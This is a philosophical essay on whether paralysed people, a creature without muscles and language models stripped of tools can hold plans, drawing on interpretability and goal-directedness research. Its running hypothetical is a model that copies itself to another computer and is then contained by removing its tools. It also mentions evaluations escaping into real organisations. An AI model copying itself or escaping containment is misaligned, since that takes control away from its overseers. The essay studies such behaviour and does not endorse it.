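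Unlike the other group, the patients who knew that they couldn't draw the circle didn't prepare to draw it. This is consistent with Davidson's condition, but they may simply not have tried. The tetraplegic people who attempted finger movements knew that they were paralysed, and their brains still produced a different pattern for each finger, so knowing that one can't move evidently doesn't always stop one from trying. Neither result settles whether a person who knows this can also *intend* to move. And since the drawing task lasts only as long as the drawing, it tests the beginning of an action more than a plan for later.

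### Limbs that were never there

All these people could once move, so a person born without a limb is a closer comparison for the creature without muscles. In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman born without forearms or legs who had vivid sensations of them. They scanned her brain while she "moved" these phantom limbs, according to *How the Mind Creates the Body and What Can Go Wrong*. The movements activated premotor and parietal areas, which are involved in preparing movements, but not the primary sensorimotor areas, which are more directly connected with the muscles and the skin.

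So it seems that a brain can represent the movement of a hand it has never had. This weakens one argument against the creature, that a being who has never moved could have no idea what moving would be. But most people born without a limb report no phantom sensations. *Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators* cites surveys in which between 8 and 18 per cent had them.

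*Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* describes four people who had no phantom hand. When researchers stimulated their motor cortex with a magnetic pulse, muscles in the stump contracted, but nobody felt a missing hand move. Brugger's patient did feel her phantom hand move under similar stimulation. Unlike people who have lost a hand in an accident, she never felt it twitch, and the feeling often came long after the pulse. The researchers suggest that the feeling came from a different type of representation than amputees have.

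It is unclear where that representation came from. Longo, Long and Haggard (2012), in *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, mention two possibilities. It may be part of the way human brains are organised from birth, or people may build it up by watching other people's bodies. The creature has neither source, because it inherited no motor system from ancestors that moved and has never seen one of its own kind take a step. The woman also belongs to a species whose members have hands, which matters on Millikan's and Lewis's theories. She could also act in many other ways.

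A person can represent a movement without being settled on making it. The woman could feel her phantom fingers bend without intending to pick anything up, just as the crime novelist can picture a robbery without planning one. And if she decided to bend a phantom finger and then felt it bend, she might say she had done what she decided to do. Her scan would then be evidence of a successful inner act, like the scan of the patient who imagined tennis.

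### Detecting an intention and carrying it out

*Prostheses for the will* (2014) describes the mental act that moves the cursor or robotic arm in such experiments as "forming and executing an intention". Birbaumer (2024), in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, compares this kind of control with normal movement, in which a command from the brain changes the world through the muscles and the person perceives the result. A brain–computer interface leaves out the muscles but keeps the other steps.

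Evidence of a plan that its bearer could never carry out is hard to find, because any method that detects an intention reliably enough to show that it is there can, in principle, also help to execute it. The man with ALS had no outward way to make himself understood between his last conversation by eye movement in February 2019 and his first success with the tone that June. The equipment that then revealed what he wanted also let him ask for it. Similarly, if a scanner can pick out a patient's intention to answer "yes", a nurse who reads the scan can act on the answer.

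The detector needn't be connected to anything. Guan and colleagues classified attempted finger movements after the sessions, so no real or artificial finger moved. But they aimed to let paralysed people control prosthetic fingers, and a faster version of the same analysis could do that. The fact that the attempts weren't carried out therefore doesn't show that they couldn't be. As with other prostheses, whether the participants already had the ability to carry them out depends on whether they could have used the device as they were.

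One can still argue from what a person does with an interface to what he had in mind before he could use it. The man with ALS probably cared about the position of his head before the speller started working. He had also asked for a new way to communicate while he could still move his eyes, and he used one as soon as the researchers found one that worked. This is roughly what we would expect if he had intended to communicate all along. But a critic can say that he only wished to communicate in the months between, and formed a new intention on day 86, when somebody told him what to do. His messages don't rule this out, and there are no recordings from those months from which anyone could decode an intention.

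This kind of argument is weaker still for the creature. Researchers can interpret a tetraplegic person's brain activity because they can tell her which finger to try to move, and because the same areas control the hand in people who aren't paralysed. Those working with the man who spelled messages gave up looking for an attempted movement and taught him that a high tone meant "yes". Engineers might likewise teach the creature to change the firing of some of its cells to make a machine push it into the shade. It could then move, and might well plan to, but that would be no evidence that it had planned to move before the machine arrived.

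## Language models: what they can carry out and what is inside them

Engineers would have to teach the creature without muscles a code before they could find out what it wants. Researchers studying a language model don't need one, because they can read every number inside the model as it runs, change those numbers, and see how the text is affected. But they have to decide what they are studying, since "the model" can mean several things and only some of them could hold a plan.

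### Four possible bearers

Training fixes the model's weights. To write text, a computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each calculation produces *activations*, temporary internal states that depend on the text so far.

The weights don't change during a conversation, so they can't store a decision the model makes in it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights hold a model's standing representations and the activations hold the ones it is currently using. On this view, the weights could contain a plan only if training had put it there.

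A single conversation is a better place to look for a new plan. Its text accumulates, and earlier text affects each new token. If the model writes "first find the folder, then open the connection", that line can still steer what it writes an hour later.

The bearer might also be a character. A model asked for a story about a robbery may invent a burglar who decides to rob a bank on Friday. To continue the story well, the model probably has to represent what the burglar intends, and this representation will affect the text. But the model is then only like a crime novelist, who has a recipe for a robbery but no plan to commit one. The helpful assistant that most chatbots present is a less clear case, because real people act on its answers.

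Finally, the bearer might be the model together with its tools, such as a program that runs the commands it writes.

### Taking the tools away

Suppose engineers give a model access to files and a network, and find that it copies itself to another computer in 80 of 100 tests. They then start a new conversation in which it sets out to copy itself again, and change its circumstances in stages while keeping the weights and the conversation the same. First they remove the tools, so its commands produce only error messages. Next they turn it into a chatbot whose text goes to a reader who won't copy the model. Finally they install a program that deletes the text before anyone sees it.

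| Bearer | Tools connected | Tools removed | Text only | Text discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Able | Momentary impossibility | Momentary impossibility | Momentary impossibility |
| Conversation | Able | Momentary impossibility | Momentary impossibility | Momentary impossibility |
| Character in a story | General incapacity | General incapacity | General incapacity | General incapacity |
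| Model together with its equipment | Able | General incapacity | General incapacity | Total incapacity |

Weights need a computer to run them, just as a pianist needs a piano to play. If the engineers reconnected the tools, the model would presumably succeed about as often as before, without any new training. So the weights have kept the general ability and lack only the opportunity. The same is true of the conversation, even if the engineers close it before the tools come back, just as a pianist tied to a chair keeps her ability to play until she dies, even if no one ever unties her.

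If we count the tools as part of the bearer, removing them is more like an amputation. What remains can still write to a reader in the text-only stage, but after that it can't affect anything outside itself. The burglar can copy files within the story, but can't touch a real computer at any stage.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, count a model's tools as part of its environment, which favours the first two rows. This approach is more useful for predicting what will happen when somebody reconnects the network. Holding the equipment fixed may be better when deciding whether a particular product is safe to sell.

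The 80 successes also matter, because if the model had failed all 100 tests with the tools connected, it would have lacked the general ability from the start, and removing the tools would not have changed that.

Even when engineers discard a language model's text, the program feeds each token back into the model before deleting it. The model can therefore still set out to prove a theorem in five steps and then write them, although nobody will read the proof. This is much like the creature's plan to think about the rock first and the cold later.

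In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that evaluations thought to be closed off had reached real organisations. A claim that a model could never act on some state may therefore be false.

### Whether writing is acting

Stalnaker's formula for desire requires a bearer to be disposed to act. Goldstein and Levinstein use it to explain one objection to saying that language models have minds. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. A model without a body only produces text, so at first sight there isn't enough behaviour to explain.

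They reply that engineers can easily remove this limit. Google's PaLM-E connects a language model to a robot arm, which can find a bag of crisps on a counter and lift it when a user asks. More recently, coding agents have carried out long programming jobs by dividing them into smaller goals, testing their code and trying something else when a plan fails. They often write a list of steps and then follow it.

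Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that text alone offers a rich enough range of actions. They imagine a person whose whole life consists of text-based actions, and see no reason to deny that she has beliefs and desires. They also cite as evidence some economic games that Mei and colleagues gave to models in 2024. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. GPT-4 made the same offers either way, but as responder it tended to ask for less if it had already played the proposer.

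The games are weak evidence of planning, since a player can respond to earlier rounds without looking ahead. The coding agents are better evidence, because their early steps make sense only given the later ones.

The robot arm and the coding agents show only that models like the one whose tools the engineers removed can act when they have the equipment. The point about text shows that a chatbot can carry out some plans as it is, such as finishing a poem, but it can't copy itself by writing to an unwilling reader. Unlike the person who lives by text, who presumably has correspondents, a model whose text is deleted has none.

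Goldstein and Levinstein leave several doubts open. Users set an agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training, instructions and prompts may have conflicting effects on its behaviour. For plans, the doubt about users seems the weakest, because the pianist can be settled on playing a programme that a promoter chose.

They think instability may be the most serious threat. A slightly different question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing one end by various means. One could reply that each session is a separate agent, so the one playing chess today has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs.

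If each session is a separate agent, a plan has to be stable only until the conversation ends. But then the bearer of a plan to copy the model next month would usually no longer exist by then. If the stable goal is to please the user, a state aimed at copying the model would have to be connected to that goal, or it would be another source of instability.

### Williams's five marks

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for people who look for mental states inside the model, because everything inside it can be inspected. The philosopher Iwan Williams has looked there for intentions. He describes five features that philosophers associate with intentions in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Iwan Williams*.

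1. *Directive function.* Like the shopper's list, an intention has the job of making the world match it.
2. *Distant outcomes.* People intend to snap their fingers now, and also to retire in thirty years.
3. *Abstraction.* A dancer may intend an exact movement, but someone can also intend to get a well-paid job without having any particular job in mind.
4. *Commitment.* An intention picks one course among competing desires, has to fit with other intentions, and resists being reopened without a reason.
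5. *Planning.* An intention creates a need for means and filters out options that conflict with it.

Williams takes the last two largely from Bratman's theory. None of the five requires the bearer to be able to do what it intends, although commitment includes a close link to producing action.

Williams treats the marks as a cluster that a state can have to different degrees, so he doesn't expect a simple yes or no. In his paper's abstract, on his PhilPeople page, he calls the result mixed, because some states in language models resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. He examined two kinds of state, function vectors and output features.

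### Function vectors

Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will probably continue with "down". It has picked up the task from the examples. Eric Todd and colleagues wanted to know how models do this.

A *function vector* combines the outputs of *attention heads*, components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. As Friedman and Duede explain, researchers find the heads that matter most for a task, average each head's output over many examples of the task, and add up the averages. Suppose there are only two such heads and two examples. If the first head outputs (2, 1) and (4, 1), its average is (3, 1). If the second outputs (0, 2) and (0, 4), its average is (0, 3). The function vector is then (3, 4), though a real one has far more entries.

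The vector alone can trigger the task. When the researchers inserted the antonym vector while a model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare". Other vectors did the same for tasks such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital.

This suggests a directive function, because the vector leads the model to perform the task and doesn't merely record that the examples were opposites. The vector also comes close to meeting Ward's conditions, since it leads to different words after different inputs, and a different vector leads to a different task. But a recipe that runs whenever it is triggered would behave in the same way. The experiment doesn't show that the model had settled on giving opposites rather than just being ready to give them.

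Another finding weakens the case for abstraction. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when they came from open-ended questions and from multiple-choice ones, meaning that they had almost no direction in common. By contrast, someone who intends to give the opposite of "up" has the same intention whether she writes the answer or ticks a box. The researchers also found other vectors, which they call *concept vectors*, that changed less with the format.

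### Choosing the rhyme first

Williams's other candidate comes from work at Anthropic, including *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Researchers there study the company's model, Claude, by training simpler components to imitate parts of it. These components have far fewer units active at once, so it is easier to match a unit or group of units, called a *feature*, with something people can recognise. An *output feature* pushes the model towards producing a particular word.

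The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude might have written this one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

An output feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. The second line was then likely to end in "rabbit", but this became unlikely when the researchers suppressed the feature. As Williams told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the feature also helped to shape the earlier words in the second line.

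The early activity alone would prove little, because a line about a carrot might activate the rabbit feature anyway. The effect of suppressing the feature shows that it influenced what the model wrote. But one couplet can't show how often a model writes this way, and the method depends on how closely the simpler components match the original.

The rabbit feature helps to produce the line's ending, though a sceptic may call it only a forecast, because training taught the model to predict text and anyone good at predicting verse would expect "rabbit" here. The volunteer with the chip in his brain could also predict his lunchtime walk without having decided on it, but his prediction, unlike the feature, played no part in bringing about what it predicted.

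Williams finds fairly good evidence of distant outcomes, abstraction and planning in these states, though "distant" is relative. Friedman and Duede report evidence of gaps of at least ten tokens, which may be no more than a line of verse, and say this suggests that much longer gaps are not impossible. Williams also finds some evidence that the states have a directive function, but notes that training on next-word prediction may not have selected them for what they do when the model writes.

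Commitment is the weakest point. Friedman and Duede describe a case in which a model has apparently settled on ending a line with "hat", yet the rival rhyme "cat" still affects how it writes the line. Williams thinks this counts against commitment, since an intention should settle which word ends the line.

Friedman and Duede aren't convinced, because people often make a plan while keeping an alternative in mind, and carry out the first in a way that leaves the second available. A conductor who is settled on the Brahms may still book a hall that would also suit the Dvořák, in case the trombonists fall ill. This reply is good but limited, because she would normally turn to the Dvořák only if something prevented the Brahms. If the model sometimes produces "cat" when nothing is wrong with "hat", it was never settled on "hat".

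### Later evidence of commitment

Two later studies bear more directly on commitment. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines models writing computer code and uses certain attention heads to read off the next sub-goal, such as the operation the next line will perform. The researchers could read it about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the previous line, and the score was above 0.90 three tokens before the model began to carry it out. The state stayed active while the sub-goal was pending and faded once the model had dealt with it. The study compares this with psychological findings that intentions stay highly active until people act on them, then subside.

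A state that fades when its goal is complete looks more like an intention than one that is only active early, because there is no reason for an association with carrots to disappear when the line is finished. But each sub-goal lasts for only a short stretch of code, so we can't tell from the result whether the state would survive an interruption or a good reason to do something else.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents that reason in writing before they act. It tracks which action the model favours at successive points in the reasoning and defines commitment as the point after which the favoured action no longer changes. The favoured action changed six times on average before commitment, which usually came around the middle of the reasoning, so the model wrote much of its reasoning after it had, in effect, chosen.

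The type of reasoning also changed. Across 1,004 decisions, 68 per cent of the sentences before commitment were about reading the situation, compared with 29 per cent afterwards. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had settled one question and moved on to others. However, the researchers could identify the point of commitment only by looking back. When the model's favourite never changed again, the model may have been resisting reconsideration, or nothing may have come up to challenge its choice. To find out which, researchers would have to give the model a weak reason to change its mind and see whether it did.

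### If the word could never come out

In the rhyme experiment, Claude could write "rabbit", and did. Suppose engineers add a filter that makes the word impossible to produce, which brings the case closer to the paralysed pianist's. The filter works after the model has calculated its probabilities. If these are 0.7 for "rabbit", 0.2 for "habit" and 0.1 for everything else, the filter changes "rabbit" to 0 and scales up the rest to total 1, so "habit" rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67.

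The filter makes a difference only at the last word. At the end of the first line, the rabbit feature becomes active as before, and it still shapes the words before the missing rhyme. So if the feature was a plan without the filter, it is hard to see why the filter would stop it from being one. The argument about the two conductors on their Monday evening applies here almost exactly. Like the lost walker, the model even acts on the state, by writing a line that leads to "rabbit".

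The researchers would also keep most of their evidence, because they could still suppress the feature and watch the probability of "rabbit" fall from 0.7, even though the word would never appear. The filter is an outside obstacle, so producing the word is a momentary impossibility.

Suppose the engineers stop the model at the end of the first line. The rabbit feature is active, but there is no second line for it to shape. Our only evidence that it is a plan is what the same feature does when the model is allowed to continue. That is reasonable evidence about a bearer with the general ability, just as we rely on the tied pianist's past concerts.

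This does not help with a model that never had the ability. If "rabbit" was never a possible output for a network, in training or afterwards, the network assigns the word no probability. Researchers identify an output feature by its effect on a word's probability, so they might find a state connected with rabbits, but they could not show that it was aimed at *writing* "rabbit". Training couldn't have favoured the state for that effect either, so the network is in the same position as the creature.

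Perhaps one could ask the filtered model what it was going to write, with the filter off for its answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives this idea some support. When researchers inserted a known concept into a model's activations, the model could sometimes detect and name it, and models showed some ability to recall their earlier internal states. But these abilities appeared only in certain conditions, and Friedman and Duede point out that models often give misleading accounts of what they have done. The model could also answer "rabbit" by reading the first line and making a new guess.

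### Evidence from behaviour

Friedman and Duede object to the method of listing the features of intentions, finding an internal state with those features, and concluding that the model has an intention. They think the same internal evidence usually fits several mental states. For example, a lawyer may *accept* for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without *believing* it. Both states would influence what she does in court, so we have to see how she behaves elsewhere to tell which one she has. A test that only looks for an internal state linked to "innocent" could not tell acceptance from belief.

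They borrow an analogy from neuroscience. Nobody would work out that birds fly by studying a single ostrich feather. We know what to look for in a feather only once we know that some birds fly by flapping their wings. Similarly, they want researchers to vary a model's training, instructions, prompts, tools and the amount of earlier conversation available to it, and see what it does.

For the rhyme, this would mean asking for the same couplet in different words, offering a better rhyme halfway through, or blocking "rabbit" and seeing whether the model tries another way to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence for a model navigating a grid.

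The demand is reasonable, and it is easier to meet for a language model than for a paralysed person. Engineers can run the same weights with and without tools, as often as they like. Their findings with the tools connected are evidence about what the state does, and remain evidence when they take the tools away. But a bearer with total incapacity has no outward actions to compare, so on Friedman and Duede's approach one could hardly ever be justified in saying that it had a plan. It doesn't follow that the bearer has no plan, and Friedman and Duede are willing to leave aside whether models have mental states in the traditional sense.

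### Whether a model can mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models have the intentions that meaning requires. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether her words are about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that this holds for language generally, since any string of sounds or letters could have had a different meaning. If a model has no such intentions, its sentences mean nothing, however useful they are to readers.

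They don't require a speaker to think consciously about meaning. An *implicit* intention, in their sense, is a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker does. But they think language models fail even this test. A model receives "bat" as a numerical code that is the same for the animal and the equipment, and all of its training rewards predicting tokens. So they say that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the missing token.

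The argument about codes seems incomplete because it covers only a word's initial code. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe, each layer of the network then adjusts that code according to the surrounding words. By the later layers, "bat" can have a different representation in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) also counts against the idea that information about communication gets lost. In six models from four families, researchers could read from the internal states what the sender of a message was trying to achieve, even when the message didn't say so. The models were less reliable at acting on this information. But representing the sender's intention is not the same as having an intention, as the burglar story shows. Williams and several colleagues disagree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about whether models have intentions of their own.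 In an abstract on PhilPeople, Williams and colleagues argue that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may occur in some AI models.

A model might have a plan to copy itself even if its outputs are meaningless. A computer responds to the form of a copy command, so it copies the file whether or not the command means anything. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument raises a problem about what the model would be planning to do. On their view, the rabbit feature is at most aimed at the token "rabbit" and has nothing to do with animals. A state that leads to a copy command might likewise be aimed only at writing the command's characters.

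If the command failed, a model aiming at a copy would try another command or look for a different connection, while a model aiming only at the characters would already have succeeded by writing them. Once the engineers have removed the tools, every command fails, so we can still learn something from whether the model keeps trying. But when they discard the text and send back no error messages, the model cannot detect the failure, and the two aims look the same.

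### Cappelen and Dever on model goals

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the view that language models have beliefs and desires. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue directly from the fact that models can answer questions and make suggestions, without first asking whether models satisfy some theory of the mind.

Cappelen and Dever are more sceptical than Friedman and Duede about studying a model's internal parts. If a human brain contained a module that constrained its behaviour but wasn't directly part of its neural circuits, someone who recorded only neurons firing would never discover the module, even though it was essential to explaining what the person did. Cappelen and Dever conclude that internal findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. Friedman and Duede agree that such findings aren't sufficient, but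 still think they are worth having.

Friedman and Duede report that Cappelen and Dever list eight features of desire and require a system to have enough of them, but not necessarily all. Someone who desires an outcome is typically disposed to do what she believes will bring it about, to be pleased when it seems to have happened, to believe that it is good, and to notice information that bears on it. The list also includes a tendency to desire what one needs to survive.

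This makes it easier for a bearer to have a goal it can't pursue. Suppose the model without tools can no longer do anything towards copying itself, but mentions of networks still capture its attention and it still produces reasons why a second copy would be good. It might then have enough of the features to count as wanting a copy, though it is much harder to say whether it could be pleased about one.

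But a system could have most of these features for two outcomes that exclude each other, such as staying on one computer and moving to another, just as people often want incompatible things. To have a plan, the model would also need to have settled on one outcome, and none of the eight features requires that.

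## Inferring goals from behaviour when the goal cannot be reached

Friedman and Duede want to see how a system behaves before anyone says what it intends. Inferring a goal from behaviour is easiest when the system reaches the goal, because an observer can see where the behaviour stops. A cat that leaves a mouse hole as soon as it has caught a mouse was probably after the mouse. If the hole has been empty for a year, the cat may wait all night, and the observer can't see whether catching a mouse would have ended the wait.

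### The missing goal

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an essay central to the founding of cybernetics, a new field of research on complex systems. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal. They define a goal, roughly, as a final state in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship fits this definition well, because it corrects its course until it hits the ship.

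The abstract of *Behavior, purpose and teleology* describes a method that considers only an object's output and how that output relates to its input. Output means any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input means any outside event that changes the object. The creature without muscles produces no output, so the method can't be applied to it.

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that people also seek things that don't exist or that they can't have, and Israel Scheffler developed the objection in 1959. Suppose an explorer spends years looking for the fountain of youth. He plainly has a purpose, but his behaviour can't be heading for a final state that relates him to the fountain, because the fountain doesn't exist.

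His route fits many missing goals equally well, even if we consider where it would take him if they existed. He would reach the fountain if it were where he thinks it is, just as a torpedo chasing a decoy would hit a ship if the decoy were one. But the same journey would take him to El Dorado if that lay in the same direction, and he will never arrive anywhere that would show which goal he had.

### How well a goal predicts choices

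The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps us predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on this view by measuring how much attributing a goal improves prediction.

In the simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It can see which one and goes left or right. Its utility U, a number for how good an outcome is, is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse can only give each direction a probability of one half. If the observer supposes that the mouse wants the cheese, they can give each action a probability proportional to exp(bU), where b represents how reliably the mouse picks the better action. If b is 0, the mouse is equally likely to go either way, and if b is very large, it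 almost always goes to the cheese.

The score uses whichever value of b predicts the mouse best. Suppose it goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best value is then b = ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does, minus the same average for the coin toss:

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.33 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37

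Scores are in nats, each about 1.44 bits. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which scores 0.19. A perfect mouse scores 0.69 and a random one scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also has a positive score, 0.37, because b can be negative.

Suppose a sheet of glass covers the cheese, so that U is −1 whichever way the mouse goes. The probability of each action is then exp(−b) ÷ (exp(−b) + exp(−b)), which is one half for every b. The assumption that the mouse wants cheese predicts its actions no better than a coin toss, so the score is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0. The score would still be 0 if the mouse ran to the cheese and scratched at the glass in every trial.

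This agrees with the paper's general result that a system has zero goal-directedness towards any utility that its decisions do not causally influence. The proof is essentially the same calculation. All ways of behaving have the same expected utility, so the only prediction we can make from the goal is that the system will choose at random.

The result also covers goals that the system can't fail to reach. The mouse scores zero again if it gets cheese whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar but more gradual effect in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. They widened the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version. The score with respect to the goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, with a low of 16.8 at three squares. They explain that when more ways of behaving succeed, success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at the goal.

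They say a good measure should satisfy the result about causal influence, since on their view a system can't be goal-directed towards what it can't affect. But when they discuss the measure's limitations, they recommend reading the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that certain variables provide, and add that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The second reading is more plausible for the mouse at the glass, since nobody would think it stopped wanting cheese when the glass went in.

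An observer can still get some evidence by choosing an outcome the mouse can affect, such as being next to the cheese. If the mouse goes there 90 per cent of the time, it scores 0.37 for that outcome. Another theorem in the paper supports looking at earlier steps. If a system's decisions can affect a distant target only through intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. So an observer could check whether the paralysed pianist's choices reliably get him to the concert hall, even though none of them will enable him to play.

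The closer the chosen outcome is to the behaviour itself, though, the less we learn from a high score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can count as perfectly directed at its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. A model without tools might score highly for writing copy commands, but this wouldn't show that it was trying to make a copy.

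### How fully a system uses its abilities

A system can also score badly because it is clumsy. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that many measures, including the previous one, don't separate a system's goals from its abilities. They ask instead how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) ÷ (E[R*] − E[R₀])

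E[R] is the model's average result on a task, E[R₀] is the average result of acting at random, and E[R*] is the best average result that anything with the model's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does only as well as chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged its abilities.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and its towers actually average 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5.

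Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve by testing it separately on each part of the task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

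A model can fail at a task and still be goal-directed. In a task that required planning two towers and then building them despite random disruptions, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high scores for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. By this standard, a weak darts player who throws as carefully as she can is fully goal-directed even though she rarely hits the bullseye.

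The formula is undefined when a model's abilities make no difference. If all the blocks are 7.5 cm tall, every tower is 15 cm and the score is 0 ÷ 0.

### Zero and undefined

To compare the two measures, suppose a language model can send either a command to copy itself or a status report. The command always produces a copy if the model's tools are connected, but neither message does if they are removed. A copy scores 1 and no copy scores 0, so choosing a message at random with the tools connected scores 0.5 on average.

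| Tools | How often the model sends the command | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 90% | 0.37 | (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 |
| Connected | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Connected | 10% | 0.37 | −0.8 |
| Removed | 90% | 0 | Undefined |
| Removed | 50% | 0 | Undefined |

An undefined score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure means roughly "cannot tell", because the formula yields no number precisely when success and failure would be no evidence of the model's aim. A score of zero doesn't always mean "no goal", because it can have two different causes. In the second row, the model could have produced a copy every time but did so only half the time, which is some evidence that it wasn't particularly aiming for one. In the last two rows, its choices made no difference to whether there was a copy, so the zero is no evidence either way. An evaluator who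 sees only the score can't tell these cases apart and has to check whether the system could have affected the outcome.

Everitt and colleagues' score can also mislead when success is nearly impossible. Suppose the copy command works once in a thousand attempts. A model that always sends it should average 0.001 copies per test, and a random one 0.0005. In 100 tests, the first model has about a 90 per cent chance of producing no copies at all. An evaluator would then calculate its score as (0 − 0.0005) ÷ (0.001 − 0.0005) = −1, as if the model had been avoiding the goal.

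Effort is often a better sign than success in such cases. Everitt and colleagues mention a psychological test in which people try to make words from a set of letters, although sometimes no word is possible. The longer someone keeps trying, the more motivated the testers take her to be. In a similar test, the researchers asked language models to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down once it reached a certain height, and the models could rebuild it or give up. Models that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on the main measure, except the Gemini models.

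Repetition by itself is weak evidence of a goal. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that counting repeated measurements can't distinguish this from deliberate effort. A model that keeps changing its method is more likely to be trying to make a copy than one that sends the same failed command 200 times, which may just be stuck.

### Intention in a mistaken agent's world

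The measures so far depend on what a system's actions actually cause. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what the agent *believes* its actions cause. (This is not the Ward who proposed the test for directive representation.) Roughly, an agent does something in order to bring about an outcome if another action would have been just as good had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

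In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons, and excludes any outcome that isn't needed to explain the choice.

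We can apply this to the model without tools, assuming it doesn't know they are gone. Its utility is 10 for a copy, −1 for sending the command and 0 for waiting.

| | Value of sending the command | Value of waiting | Value of waiting if a copy were guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model believes | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | 10 |
| What is true | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The model rates sending the command above waiting, but it would rate waiting at least as highly if a copy were guaranteed. So the model sends the command to produce a copy, even though the command can't produce one. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same model a score of zero when applied to the actual world.

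If a model knows its tools are gone but still sends the command, it must have some reason other than the command's usual effect, such as satisfying a tester, because Ward and colleagues prove that agents intentionally cause only outcomes they believe they can affect. Under Davidson's belief condition, the paralysed pianist could likewise intend to play at breakfast but not at supper.

The definition covers the intention *with which* someone acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future. So it can apply to the pianist's call to the tuner, but we can't use it to determine whether he is settled on playing in the evening. It could apply to the creature without muscles only if deciding to move is itself an action and the creature mistakenly believes that deciding will get it into the shade.

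### Testing by giving the system what it wants

Researchers can't easily find out what a language model believes its actions cause, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which they bring an outcome about and see whether the system changes what it does. In one demonstration, they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a good choice when the user mentioned one first, but kept steering the conversation towards bananas when the user mentioned an apple.

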